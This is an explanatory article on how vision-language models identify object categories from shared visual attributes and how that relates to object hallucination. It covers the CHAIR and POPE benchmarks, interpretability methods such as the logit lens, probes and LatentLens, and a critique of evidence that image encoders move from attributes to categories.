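# Semantic disambiguation of object categories in vision-language models, and its relation to hallucination

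## What is semantic disambiguation, and what counts as a hallucinated object?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to caption photographs and answer questions about them. Sometimes the text mentions an object that is not in the photograph, an error called object hallucination. One suspected source is semantic disambiguation, the step in which a model identifies one particular kind of object from visible properties that many kinds share.

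In a photograph of a kitchen shelf, a blurred patch at the back might look round, pale and slightly glossy, like glazed ceramic. It could be a bowl, a plate standing on its edge or the base of a lamp. To choose the right noun, the model needs another cue, perhaps a visible rim or the cups next to the object. If it writes "lamp" when the object is a bowl, the caption includes a lamp that isn't on the shelf.

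Roundness and glaze are attributes, which are visible properties such as colour, texture, material or shape that different kinds of object can share. "Bowl" is an object category, a kind of thing. Categories can be broad or narrow, so the same creature can be classed as an animal, a bird or a sparrow. Linguists have long used "disambiguation" for choosing among the meanings of a word like "bank". Here, the ambiguity is in the picture. Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced this sense in *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) as a name for the later of two stages they observed inside an image encoder.

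### From pixels to the next word

A typical vision-language model consists of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. Much of the research on how these models work internally uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and was introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It is old by now, but its weights are public and its dimensions are easy to follow.

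The image encoder divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels square. The blurred bowl might cover a dozen of them. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, here a list of 1,024 numbers, and adds a second vector that marks the patch's place in the grid.

These vectors then pass through 24 layers. Each layer is a round of computation, with its own learned weights, that updates every vector. It includes an attention step, which mixes information from other patches into each patch's vector and gives more weight to the patches whose vectors match it well. This way, a patch that shows only white glaze can pick up evidence of a rim three patches away. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received instead of overwriting it, so the results of early layers remain mixed into the later vectors. This running sum is called the residual stream.

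The encoder's output then passes through the connector. In the original LLaVA, the connector is a single matrix of learned weights W. *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the 2023 paper on that model, gives the formula H = W · Z, where Z is the encoder's output and H is a set of vectors of the same length as the language model's word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead, as *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes. This network turns each list of 1,024 numbers into a list of 4,096. The resulting 576 vectors are the visual tokens. They have the same format as word vectors, but a visual token need not match the vector of any actual word.

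The language model, Vicuna-7B, passes the visual tokens and the words of the user's request through 32 more layers as one sequence. Attention now runs in only one direction, so each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. At the last position, an output layer converts the final vector into a score for each of about 32,000 vocabulary entries, which are words or pieces of words. In most tests, the model appends the highest-scoring entry to the sequence and repeats the process.

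This design does not determine where, along the 24 encoder layers and 32 language-model layers, the model comes to represent the round patch as a bowl. The noun can also come from either the image or the preceding text. Once the caption reads "a shelf with cups and a", the model will give "bowl" a high score almost regardless of the patch. A wrong noun alone is therefore weak evidence that disambiguation failed.

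### Four errors that are easy to confuse

Suppose the object on the shelf is a ceramic bowl. A caption can go wrong by adding a vase that is not there, calling the bowl a vase, calling it a metal bowl, or leaving it out. The added vase and the misnamed bowl are both object hallucinations, because the caption names a vase and the picture has none. Only the misnamed bowl is directly a failure to infer the right category from the object's attributes. Calling it a metal bowl gets the category right but an attribute wrong. Leaving the bowl out is a failure of coverage, though it may not be an error at all, since a caption is a summary.

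There is some evidence that these errors have different causes. In *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of about 10,000 cases, each with an image, a true description and a copy of that description with one error added. A model fails a case when it gives the false description the higher probability. They compared models with different image encoders. The version with CLIP, the encoder used in LLaVA-1.5, did well at judging whether an object is present, while a version with DINOv2, an encoder known for capturing fine visual detail, did better on colour. If all the errors had the same cause, changing the encoder should make them all more common or all less common.

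The two most widely used tests of object hallucination, CHAIR and POPE, draw the lines elsewhere.

| Error (the picture shows a ceramic bowl and no vase) | CHAIR | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| Absent object: "a vase beside the bowl" | Counts it | Counts a "yes" to a question about a vase |
| Wrong category: "a vase" for the bowl | Counts the vase, exactly as above | Counts a "yes" to vase and a "no" to bowl, as unrelated errors |
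| Wrong attribute: "a metal bowl" | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Missed object: no bowl in the answer | Ignores it | Counts a "no" to a question about a bowl |

Neither test, then, separates a misnamed object from an invented one, so the standard scores make it hard to tell how much hallucination comes from disambiguation errors.

### How CHAIR scores a caption

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It works on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked every instance of 80 object categories. A program finds the nouns in a caption that refer to these categories and checks each against the picture's annotations and against captions people wrote for the picture. With only one of these sources, the program flags too many objects as hallucinated.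 For example, the annotators' category is "dining table", but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables.

CHAIR's per-object score is the fraction of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and its per-caption score is the fraction of captions with at least one hallucinated object. One of the captioning systems in the 2018 study described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image contained no bench. The caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so its per-object score is 0.33 and its per-caption score is 1. A second system left out the bench and scored 0 on both. If one system had written both captions, it would have mentioned five objects, one of them hallucinated, for a per-object score of 0.20 and a per-caption score of 0.50.

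The woman counts as a "person" because CHAIR relies on a list of synonyms for each category. On the same list, "pickup", "lorry" and "firetruck" all count as "truck". This is sensible for catching invented objects, but it means CHAIR cannot detect when a model gets the broad category right but the specific type wrong, such as when it calls a fire engine a pickup. CHAIR also ignores words outside its 80 categories. The list includes "bowl" and "vase" but not "lamp", so CHAIR would not penalize the model for the lamp on the kitchen shelf.

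String matching introduces its own errors. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had to remove "orange" from their analysis because the program kept counting the colour as the fruit. A more general flaw is that CHAIR treats every mention of an object as a claim that it is present, even in phrases like "No cars are visible" or "a bench for people to sit on". In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) tested five models and found that CHAIR marked about half of such mentions as hallucinations.

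### How POPE scores yes and no

CHAIR scores also shift with the wording of the request. With the original LLaVA, the per-object score rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when the prompt asked for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption". Li, Du and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* and proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a steadier alternative. In POPE, the model answers direct questions such as "Is there a bowl in the image?" The standard version has 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones.

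The absent objects are chosen in three ways, each producing a separate set of 3,000 questions. The random set uses objects chosen at random. The popular set uses the most common objects in the collection that are missing from the photograph. The adversarial set uses the missing objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph. For example, a photograph of a kitchen without a refrigerator is paired with a question about a refrigerator.

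For a worked score, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, give full counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which they ran at reduced numerical precision. On the adversarial set the model said "yes" to 1,174 of the 1,500 present objects and to 182 of the 1,500 absent ones. Precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, is 1,174 / 1,356, or 0.866. Recall, the share of present objects it affirmed, is 1,174 / 1,500, or 0.783. POPE's headline number, F1, combines them:

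F1 = 2 × 1,174 / (2 × 1,174 + 182 + 326) = 0.822

The 326 in the formula is the number of present objects that the model denied. These lower the score more than the 182 hallucinations do, so a low F1 on a "hallucination benchmark" can mostly reflect missed objects. The false "yes" answers are more informative here. Out of 1,500 absent objects in each set, the model said "yes" to 43 in the random set, 112 in the popular set and 182 in the adversarial set. Its hallucination rate thus ranges from about 3% to 12%, depending on how well the object suits the scene.

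POPE itself needs no synonym list, since its questions use COCO's category names and the answers are "yes" or "no". Li, Zhao and colleagues used CHAIR-style synonyms with POPE because they answered its questions from words decoded from the model's internal vectors, and a decoded word like "pickup" had to count as "truck".

Published POPE scores can depend on how evaluators read the model's answer. Some evaluation code ignores the generated text and compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no" in the vocabulary, which contains several variants of each word. When Jayakumar and Thilak compared a pair of variants that LLaVA-1.5-7B never produces in the answer position, F1 on the adversarial set fell from 0.822 to 0.761, a larger change than the improvements many papers claim, even though the model's behaviour was unchanged.

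The answer key also contains errors that bear directly on disambiguation. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-label all 500 photographs. They found that 9.3% of the official "yes" answers were wrong and that another 13.8% of those questions had no clear answer. Most of the errors confused an object with a similar or related one, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. A model that made the same mistake as the annotator was marked correct. With corrected labels, the number of false "yes" answers from Ovis2-8B, an open model, rose from 22 to 45 on the random set, and InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first to tenth of 17 models on average F1.

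### How often current models hallucinate

The best recent figures for captions come from Hsu and colleagues, who had five open models each describe 2,000 COCO photographs in detail and excluded mentions that didn't assert an object was present. LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated 28.2% of the objects it asserted. The rates for the four newer models were much lower, at 8.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 7.0% for InternVL3-8B, 6.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 5.7% for LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B.

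Chen and colleagues' data, which use CHAIR's own labels on 5,000 photographs, suggest less progress. The researchers do not report a hallucination rate, but their tables include the score of a random detector, which by construction equals the share of objects that CHAIR flags. That share is 25.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 20.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 15.1% for Gemma-4-E4B.

The two studies use different models and count hallucinations differently. Newer models hedge and negate more than LLaVA-1.5, which CHAIR penalises, but such mentions make up only 4 to 5% of the objects they name, too few to explain the whole gap. Caption length probably matters too, because hallucinations tend to come late in a caption and Hsu and colleagues cut captions off at 128 tokens. Their figures fit the definition of hallucination better, so a fair estimate is that a recent open model of about 8 billion parameters hallucinates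 roughly one in fifteen of the objects it asserts in a description of moderate length. The rate may well be higher in longer descriptions.

Older scores are only of historical interest. Captioning systems from 2018 included a hallucinated object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions on the main COCO test set, but each caption was a single short sentence. In 2023, the original LLaVA answered "yes" to 99% of POPE's adversarial questions, and its F1 of 0.67 was the same as it would have been for answering "yes" every time.

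Large commercial models also still make mistakes when the test is hard enough. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tests models with questions about objects across several images. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.4% correctly and GPT-5 63.1%, against an average of 36.1% over 29 models. These figures are accuracies on deliberately difficult questions, so they cannot be compared with the caption rates above.

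## How can one tell what a model has identified at a given layer?

At every layer, a vision-language model holds a vector for each image patch. These vectors have no labels, so to find out whether one represents a bear or just something furry, researchers translate it into words, train a small classifier on it, or alter it and check whether the model's answer changes. These methods support different conclusions, and part of the disagreement over when models recognise objects comes from confusing those conclusions.

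### The logit lens

The cheapest method reuses the model's own output layer, which gives each vocabulary entry a score, or logit. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, applied the output layer to vectors from earlier in the network, a technique now known as the logit lens. If h is a vector from some layer and W_U is the output layer's weight matrix, the lens computes

softmax(W_U h)

The product W_U h contains one logit per vocabulary entry. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Before the multiplication by W_U, h usually goes through the model's final rescaling step.

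Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "fur", "bear" and "dog", and h comes from a patch on a bear's back. At a shallow layer the logits are 2, 1 and 1. Since e² is about 7.39 and e is about 2.72, the probability of "fur" is 7.39 / 12.83, or 0.58, and "bear" and "dog" have probabilities of 0.21 each. At a deep layer the logits are 1, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. Taken at face value, these probabilities mean that the model identified the patch first as fur and then as a bear, which is the order semantic disambiguation predicts.

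The probabilities are relative, though. If the "fur" logit fell from 2 to 1 and nothing else changed, "bear" would rise from 0.21 to 0.33 without any new evidence of a bear, and it would still be tied with "dog". The gap between rival categories therefore matters more for disambiguation than which word ranks first.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the lens to the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. In the later layers, many patches decoded to words for what they showed, even though training never requires the model to predict a word at an image position. A patterned sweater produced the fragments "swe" and "diam", presumably from "sweater" and "diamond". Decoding every patch this way produces a token map, a grid of words laid over the picture.

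The logit lens can mislead because it assumes that early layers store information in the format the output layer uses. Suppose layer 5 represents bears along one direction in the vector space, and later layers move this information to the direction W_U reads. Until then, the "bear" logit stays low, even if the vectors separate bears from dogs perfectly. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the lens is biased towards certain tokens in text-only models, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. The lens can also mislead in late layers of vision-language models. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), image patches decoded to commas and to words like "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component associated with text in general, the patches decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck" instead.

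*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) points out that even when the lens returns a correct word, it cannot show whether the meaning came from the image encoder and connector or whether the language model added it.

### Trained probes

A probe gets around the format problem by learning where to look. A researcher collects vectors from one layer, labels each with a fact such as "bear" or "dog", and trains a small classifier on them, usually a linear one:

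ŷ = softmax(W h + b)

The formula resembles the logit lens, but W and b are learned from the labelled examples instead of taken from the model. If the probe classifies vectors from new pictures correctly, that layer contains enough information to work out the label. Repeating this at each layer gives an accuracy curve that seems to show at which layer the category appears.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes several ways probes mislead. For example, a probe can rely on something that is merely correlated with the label. Photographs of bears often show forests, and each patch's vector already includes information from other patches, so a "bear" probe might be detecting trees.

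A large non-linear probe could combine fur, size and ear shape into "bear" by itself, even if the model never does. The probe would then be doing the disambiguation that the researcher hopes to find in the model. This is a reason to prefer simple probes, and also to run a control task, in which the same probe learns randomly assigned labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 90% on real labels and 85% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its success could be memorisation. The control task does not, however, show whether the probe is detecting the bear or the trees that often appear behind it.

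A failed probe is also ambiguous, because the information may be present but the probe too simple to detect it. Even a good probe can detect information the model never uses. Barez and colleagues note that a vector may contain leftovers from earlier processing that play no role in later layers.

### Causal tests

To find out whether a model depends on some information, researchers have to remove or alter that information. In token ablation, they replace the visual tokens that cover an object with a neutral vector. Neo and colleagues used the average visual token from 50,000 pictures, which keeps the input close to what the language model normally receives. They then asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe the picture, to say whether the object was present, and to answer open questions such as "What is on the bed?" They measured the share of correct answers that became wrong after the ablation.

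A model can guess a hidden object from the rest of the scene, so the experiment used only pictures in which the model named the object when it was visible but not when noise covered it. As a control, ablating randomly chosen tokens did far less damage than ablating the object's own tokens.

Attention blocking cuts connections between vectors without editing the vectors themselves. The language model already uses a mask to stop tokens from attending to later ones. Setting another entry of the mask to minus infinity gives the chosen connection zero weight. Neo and colleagues blocked the connection from the object's tokens to the last position, where the model computes the next word, over about ten layers at a time. If the answer gets worse only when they block, say, layers 15 to 24, the information probably moves through that connection in those layers.

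If ablating tokens doesn't change the answer, the information they held may still matter, because the model may have another copy of it or another route to the answer. Ablating a bear's tokens also removes visual features such as fur along with any information about the category "bear", so it shows where the model gets its information about the object but not whether that information already includes a category.

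More selective interventions exist. In amnesic probing, researchers first train a probe for a property and then remove only the direction w that the probe relies on:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing category information from a layer leaves the model unable to tell bears from dogs but still able to describe the fur, the model was using that information. In activation patching, researchers instead copy the relevant component of the model's activations for a bear picture into its processing of a dog picture, then check whether the answer moves towards "bear". Both methods depend on separating category information cleanly from other information, and Barez and colleagues warn that removing one concept can damage others or leave traces behind.

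### Readable, present and used

The category "bear" is *readable* if a particular method can extract it from a vector. It is *present* if the vector contains information that distinguishes a bear from the alternatives, even if no known method can extract it. It is *used* if changing that information changes the model's answer.

A well-controlled reading is good evidence that the category is present. In most current models, the visual tokens come before the question, so a "bear" found in one of them cannot have come from a question about bears. A failed reading is only weak evidence that the category is absent, and neither result shows that the model uses it. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) studies the gap between what a model encodes and what it uses with VELens, a probe based on how highly the logit lens ranks the relevant words.

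### LatentLens

If early visual tokens look meaningless through the logit lens, they may lack meaning, or the logit lens may be unable to reveal it. The logit lens compares each token's vector with a fixed set of output vectors, one per vocabulary entry. To test whether the meaning was there, *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compared each vector with those a language model produces while processing words in sentences.

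To build the comparison set, they ran about 3 million short descriptions of image regions through each language model and stored the resulting word vectors from eight layers. For a visual token h and a stored vector r, they computed the cosine similarity,

cos(h, r) = h · r / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The five most similar word vectors, along with their sentences, serve as the description. A patch on a church tower, for example, matched "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". The layers need not correspond, so a visual token entering the language model can match a word vector from layer 8.

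The main experiment used nine models, each pairing one of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B) with one of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). The researchers trained only the connectors, so the language models could not adapt to images.

The evaluation used 100 patches from 100 pictures for each model and layer. GPT-5 received the picture, with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five candidate words. It classified each word by whether it named something visible in the box, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. A patch counted as "interpretable" if at least one word matched in any of these ways. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68.

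At the lower layers, the logit lens made fewer than 25% of visual tokens interpretable in all nine models. LatentLens made roughly 60 to 85% interpretable across all layers in almost every model, although some OLMo versions fell to about 53% at the last layer. In separate tests of existing models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 55 to 62%.

The OLMo models show that the choice of lens can change how early recognition appears to happen. LatentLens found related words for most image patches from the earliest layers. Under the logit lens, the interpretable share of the same patches reached 60 to 80% at layers 24 and 30, so a researcher using only that lens might conclude that recognition happens late.

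The vectors also changed less than the logit lens suggests. In the nine models, visual tokens often kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 to their original versions through the middle layers, while ordinary text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Visual tokens entering the language model most resembled word vectors from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. Their format apparently matches neither the input vocabulary nor the output layer. A late rise under the logit lens may therefore reflect a change in the format of content that was already present.

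The logit lens also tends to give the word that would come next. For example, given an image of the written word "couch", it could return "potato".

The LatentLens results do not establish that a model identifies the category early, because a visual token can count as interpretable without matching the object's name. A patch of a bear would qualify if it matched "brown". In one control experiment, Krojer and colleagues trained a version of OLMo with CLIP only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture. About 38% of its visual tokens still counted as interpretable, because they matched a few generic words such as "upper" and "background". In the main experiment, only about 45 to 50% of the matched words were nouns, and the scoring did not check whether a noun was the exact category. LatentLens therefore weakens the case for late identification more than it supports early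 identification. Krojer and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether the words they found affect the model's answers.

LatentLens has also needed correction. Its scores had dipped sharply at some layers of Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. A November 2026 update traced the dips to a few stored word vectors that were the nearest match for most visual tokens, regardless of the image. After each dimension was rescaled, the three models' scores stayed at roughly 50 to 80% across all layers.

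### Correcting the logit lens layer by layer

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the output layer but adds a learned translation for each layer ℓ:

softmax(W_U(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Krojer and colleagues tried this on four of their nine models and found little benefit. The average interpretable share rose from 7.1% to 8.9% for LLaMA3 with SigLIP and fell from 34.3% to 25.2% for OLMo with CLIP.

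In *VisLens*, He, Kim and Akata (2026) had much more success using a small non-linear network as the translator. They worked with LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, but do not say which one produced their layer-by-layer results. For small objects in COCO photographs, they looked for the object's name or a synonym among the words decoded from the patches it covered. They found it for 56.7% of these objects before the first language-model layer and for 58.2% at the last layer, where no translation is needed.

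These results conflict less than they seem to. A tuned lens is trained to match the final layer's reading, so it has little to learn from when that reading is poor, as it probably was for LLaMA3 with SigLIP. In OLMo with CLIP, where the logit lens works better, the tuned lens helped in early layers but collapsed in late ones, which lowered its average.

Another difficulty is that the translator is trained to predict the model's later reading. If small round ears and brown fur at layer 5 nearly always lead to "bear" at layer 30, the translator can learn to output "bear" at layer 5, before the model has taken that step. Studies of text models have found that the tuned lens does this, skipping intermediate steps and going straight to the final answer. VisLens therefore shows that early visual tokens contain enough information to predict the later reading, but not that the model has already chosen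 a category.

An earlier reading is also not necessarily more useful. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used the logit lens and the tuned lens to choose the layer of Gemma-2-2B, a text model, where adding a vector would best change the output. Using the logit lens led to the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five groups of concepts, while using the tuned lens did so for only one.

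The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, avoids imitating the final answer. It measures how a small change to a vector at layer ℓ would change the final vector. Averaging these effects over many prompts gives a matrix J_ℓ, and the reading is

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where "norm" is the model's final rescaling step. This is closer to a causal test, but it uses average effects of tiny changes, so a strong reading does not prove that the vector matters in a particular picture.

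*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) applied the method to GLM-5.2, whose language model has 743 billion parameters. In one example, the patches showing a dog read as "dog" from layer 12 onwards, contrary to the impression given by the logit lens. That is surprisingly early, because according to Barez and colleagues, the method's readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network, and noisy before that. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extends the method back through the connector into the image encoder, so one kind of lens can be applied to both halves of a model.

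### Reading a category and then changing it

In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) built a lens from attention heads (the parallel units within an attention step) that help a model copy out text in a picture. When they redirected such heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to a bird's wing, the model wrote "feathers". They then summed the weights of the top 10% of these heads into a single matrix L and applied the logit lens to L h.

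The resulting verbalization lens produced meaningful words from the language model's input onwards in all four models tested. It did about as well as LatentLens on three and averaged 40.5 percentage points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, though that comparison predates the LatentLens correction. The lens was much better at detecting objects than at locating them. The strongest reading for a word like "backpack" anywhere in the picture almost perfectly separated pictures with a backpack from those without one. But for Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap between the patches the lens marked and the object's true area was only 0.19 out of 1, compared with 0.16 for the logit lens. A correct word somewhere in the picture is therefore poor evidence that the model has identified a particular patch.

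The same matrix also made a causal test possible. To replace one category with another, Feucht and colleagues ran L approximately in reverse to find a direction v for each word, and edited every visual token:

h′ = h − λ v_old + αλ v_new

Here λ measures how strongly the token already points towards the old category, so patches without the object hardly change. The factor α sets the strength of the replacement. Replacing "ant" with "iPod" in Qwen3-VL-2B led the model to describe an iPod resting on a green plant stem, with a "glossy, reddish-brown finish". The replacement changed the category but kept the ant's colour and sheen, which ordinary token ablation cannot do.

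The edit had to be strong, with α set to 4 in this example, so the model may respond more to the added category than it normally would to a category it had identified itself. The result is good evidence that category information in visual tokens can determine what the model writes. But because Feucht and colleagues changed the tokens at every layer at once, it doesn't show at which layer that information becomes decisive.

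## Does the image encoder go from attributes to categories?

Li, Zhao and colleagues observed semantic disambiguation in the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B while studying what its patch vectors represent after each of its 24 layers. They first clustered the vectors by similarity, but the clusters got worse in deeper layers. They then used the logit lens, which maps vectors to words. The lens works on vectors from the language model, so they had to find a way to feed the encoder's intermediate outputs into that model.

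### Cutting the encoder short

To examine encoder layer 10, for example, they removed layers 11 to 24 and sent layer 10's output through the connector and language model. At language-model layer 25, they decoded each visual token to its highest-scoring word. They chose layer 25 by running the intact model on 500 photographs with labelled objects from the GQA dataset and finding where patches decoded most clearly to the objects' names.

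The resulting words form a token map for each encoder layer. In the maps from the first few layers, most patches decode to punctuation or blank space. Words like "fur" and "yellow" appear next, and names like "bear" and "rock" replace them in deeper layers.

To measure this shift, the researchers drew up a list of attribute words and a list of names for each main object in a picture. The attribute ratio is

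r_A = (1/N) Σ_m Σ_{w in A_m} count(w)

where N is the number of patches, A_m is the attribute list for object m, and count(w) is the number of patches that decode to the word w. The name ratio, r_R, uses the lists of names instead. The paper illustrates a token map with a 4-by-4 grid in which two patches read "fur", one "paw", one "bear", four "rock", three "log" and five "water". If the bear, rock, log and water all count as main objects, r_A is 2/16, or 0.125, and r_R is 13/16, or 0.81. "Paw" names a part, so it probably counts towards neither.

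Across 50 GQA images, the attribute ratio began to rise at encoder layer 5, peaked at around layer 15 and then fell abruptly as object names replaced attribute words. Li, Zhao and colleagues concluded that the encoder works in two stages, attribute recognition followed by semantic disambiguation.

The ratios come from a small sample of fifty pictures and cover only LLaVA-1.5-7B. They also depend on word lists that the researchers made themselves, so leaving out a common attribute word could move the peak. The paper's coloured maps, in which patches gradually fill in the shape of a bear, show tidier outlines than the raw words would. When a patch's word was on none of the lists, the program gave the patch the most common label among its neighbours.

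Another problem is that each patch gets only one word, so a patch labelled "bear" cannot also be labelled "fur". The drop after layer 15 therefore shows that names outrank attributes, not that the encoder has discarded them. There is good evidence that encoders keep attributes. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained a network to rebuild photographs from the last-layer vectors of SigLIP and SigLIP2, two encoders similar to CLIP. The rebuilt pictures kept their colours, and rotating the vectors in a particular way swapped red and blue. The experiment covered only the last layer, but attributes should be hardest to find there if categories replace them.

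### Why 50% accuracy need not mean guessing

As a second test, Li, Zhao and colleagues used the token maps to answer the 3,000 questions in POPE's random set. The answer was "yes" if any word in the map matched the object in the question or a synonym, and "no" otherwise. A strict version used only each patch's top word, and a loose version used its top three. Accuracy stayed at about 50% or slightly below until layer 11 or 12 and then climbed steadily. The researchers described the model as guessing at random up to that point.

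Their scoring rule allows a simpler explanation. Half of the questions are about absent objects, so if TP is the number of present objects the rule finds and FP is the number of absent objects it wrongly finds,

accuracy = (TP + 1,500 − FP) / 3,000 = 0.5 + (TP − FP) / 3,000

If no word ever matches, TP and FP are both zero, so accuracy is exactly 50% and recall is 0. Random guessing would also give about 50% accuracy, but its recall would be about 0.5 because it would affirm about half of the present objects. Recall therefore separates the two cases. The paper plots recall for each layer, but it gives no values and bases its argument on accuracy.

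The token maps support the first explanation. If most patches in an early map decode to punctuation or blank space, there are few names to match and the rule will give "no" for nearly everything, so recall should be close to zero. Accuracy slightly below 50% fits too, because it takes only a few more false matches than true ones. For instance, 20 true matches and 35 false ones would give an accuracy of 49.5%. If this explanation is right, the early layers show missed objects and almost no hallucinated ones. The test also bypasses the model's "yes" or "no" answers, so it can't show what LLaVA would have answered with a shortened encoder.

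With the full encoder, the token-map scores nearly matched those from LLaVA's normal answers. That is good evidence that the maps reflect what the model recognises once the encoder has finished, but it does not validate the early maps.

The two stages also look less separate when compared layer by layer. POPE accuracy starts to improve at layer 11 or 12, while attribute words keep increasing until about layer 15. A single matching patch is enough for a "yes", so in these layers some patches probably already decode to object names while many others still decode to attributes.

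### The connector problem

LLaVA's connector learned to translate vectors from only one layer of the encoder. If layer 8 represented categories in a format the connector cannot translate, the token map would still be blank. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix and say that training a separate connector for each layer would be more rigorous. They left that for future work because of the resources it would require.

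In the main text, they defend their shortcut by pointing to the residual stream, the running sum of what the layers add. The vector at layer 23 can be written as

x₂₃ = x₈ + u₉ + u₁₀ + … + u₂₃

where each u is what one layer added. Since x₈ is part of the sum the connector was trained on, they argue, the connector should have learned to handle x₈ as well.

This doesn't follow, because the connector was trained to translate the whole sum and never received x₈ alone. Later layers may also cancel or transform what earlier layers added. LLaVA-1.5's connector is a non-linear two-layer network, so its output for x₈ isn't simply one part of its usual output. It would be if the connector were a single matrix, but the language model would still be missing the other parts.

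Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide evidence against the defence in *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*. They compared the vectors from all 24 layers of CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder LLaVA-1.5 uses, and found three groups of layers with similar vectors within each group: 1 to 12, 13 to 20 and 21 to 24. Vectors from the first and last groups had low similarity. The token maps begin to produce correct POPE answers close to the boundary between the first two groups, so part of that improvement may come from the vectors reaching a format the connector can translate.

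The same researchers also ran an experiment close to the missing one. They trained 24 LLaVA-style models, each using the output of a different CLIP layer, with a new connector and a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. The table gives some of the models' scores on POPE and on TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures.

| CLIP layer used | POPE | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 75.2 | 8.3 |
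| 11 | 79.2 | 10.7 |
| 12 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| 16 | 84.3 | 28.1 |
| 20 | 84.8 | 32.1 |
| 23 | 84.0 | 33.7 |
| 24 | 83.7 | 30.6 |

If the POPE figures are F1 scores, as is common, always answering "yes" would score 66.7, and the model using layer 1 is barely better than that. If they are accuracies, the baseline is 50. The POPE score rises by 9 points between layers 1 and 11, although the token maps showed no improvement over those layers. Unlike the TextVQA score, it doesn't jump at layer 12. After layer 16 it stays roughly flat, apart from dips of about three points at layers 19 and 21.

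So useful information about objects builds up well before layer 11, but the early layers may not contain categories. Training adjusted the language model as well as the connector, so the language model could have learned to infer "bear" from fur and shape itself. Some POPE questions also require little more than recognising the type of scene. For example, a picture that is mostly blue and sand-coloured probably doesn't contain a refrigerator.

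### Evidence from the encoder alone

Studying the encoder directly avoids the connector problem. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) does this by labelling individual neurons, the separate numbers in a layer's output. It covers four encoders with 12 layers and 768 neurons per layer: CLIP, DINOv2, MAE (trained to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures) and a standard vision transformer trained to classify images.

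They showed each encoder 113,305 pictures and recorded which ones activated each neuron most. A separate copy of CLIP then scored how well each of 20,000 common English words fitted those pictures, and the best-fitting word became the neuron's label. Because many labels fitted poorly, they kept only those that scored above the average for their layer, which left about 310 to 330 neurons per layer. They sorted the remaining 1,450 words into categories using chatbots and some manual correction.

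In all four encoders, colour was the main category in the first layer and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers. Objects, animals and plants had a small share at first and dominated the late layers. The number of different words used as labels also grew, from fewer than 100 in early layers to about twice as many in late ones. In the first layer of the standard vision transformer, 19 neurons had the label "green".

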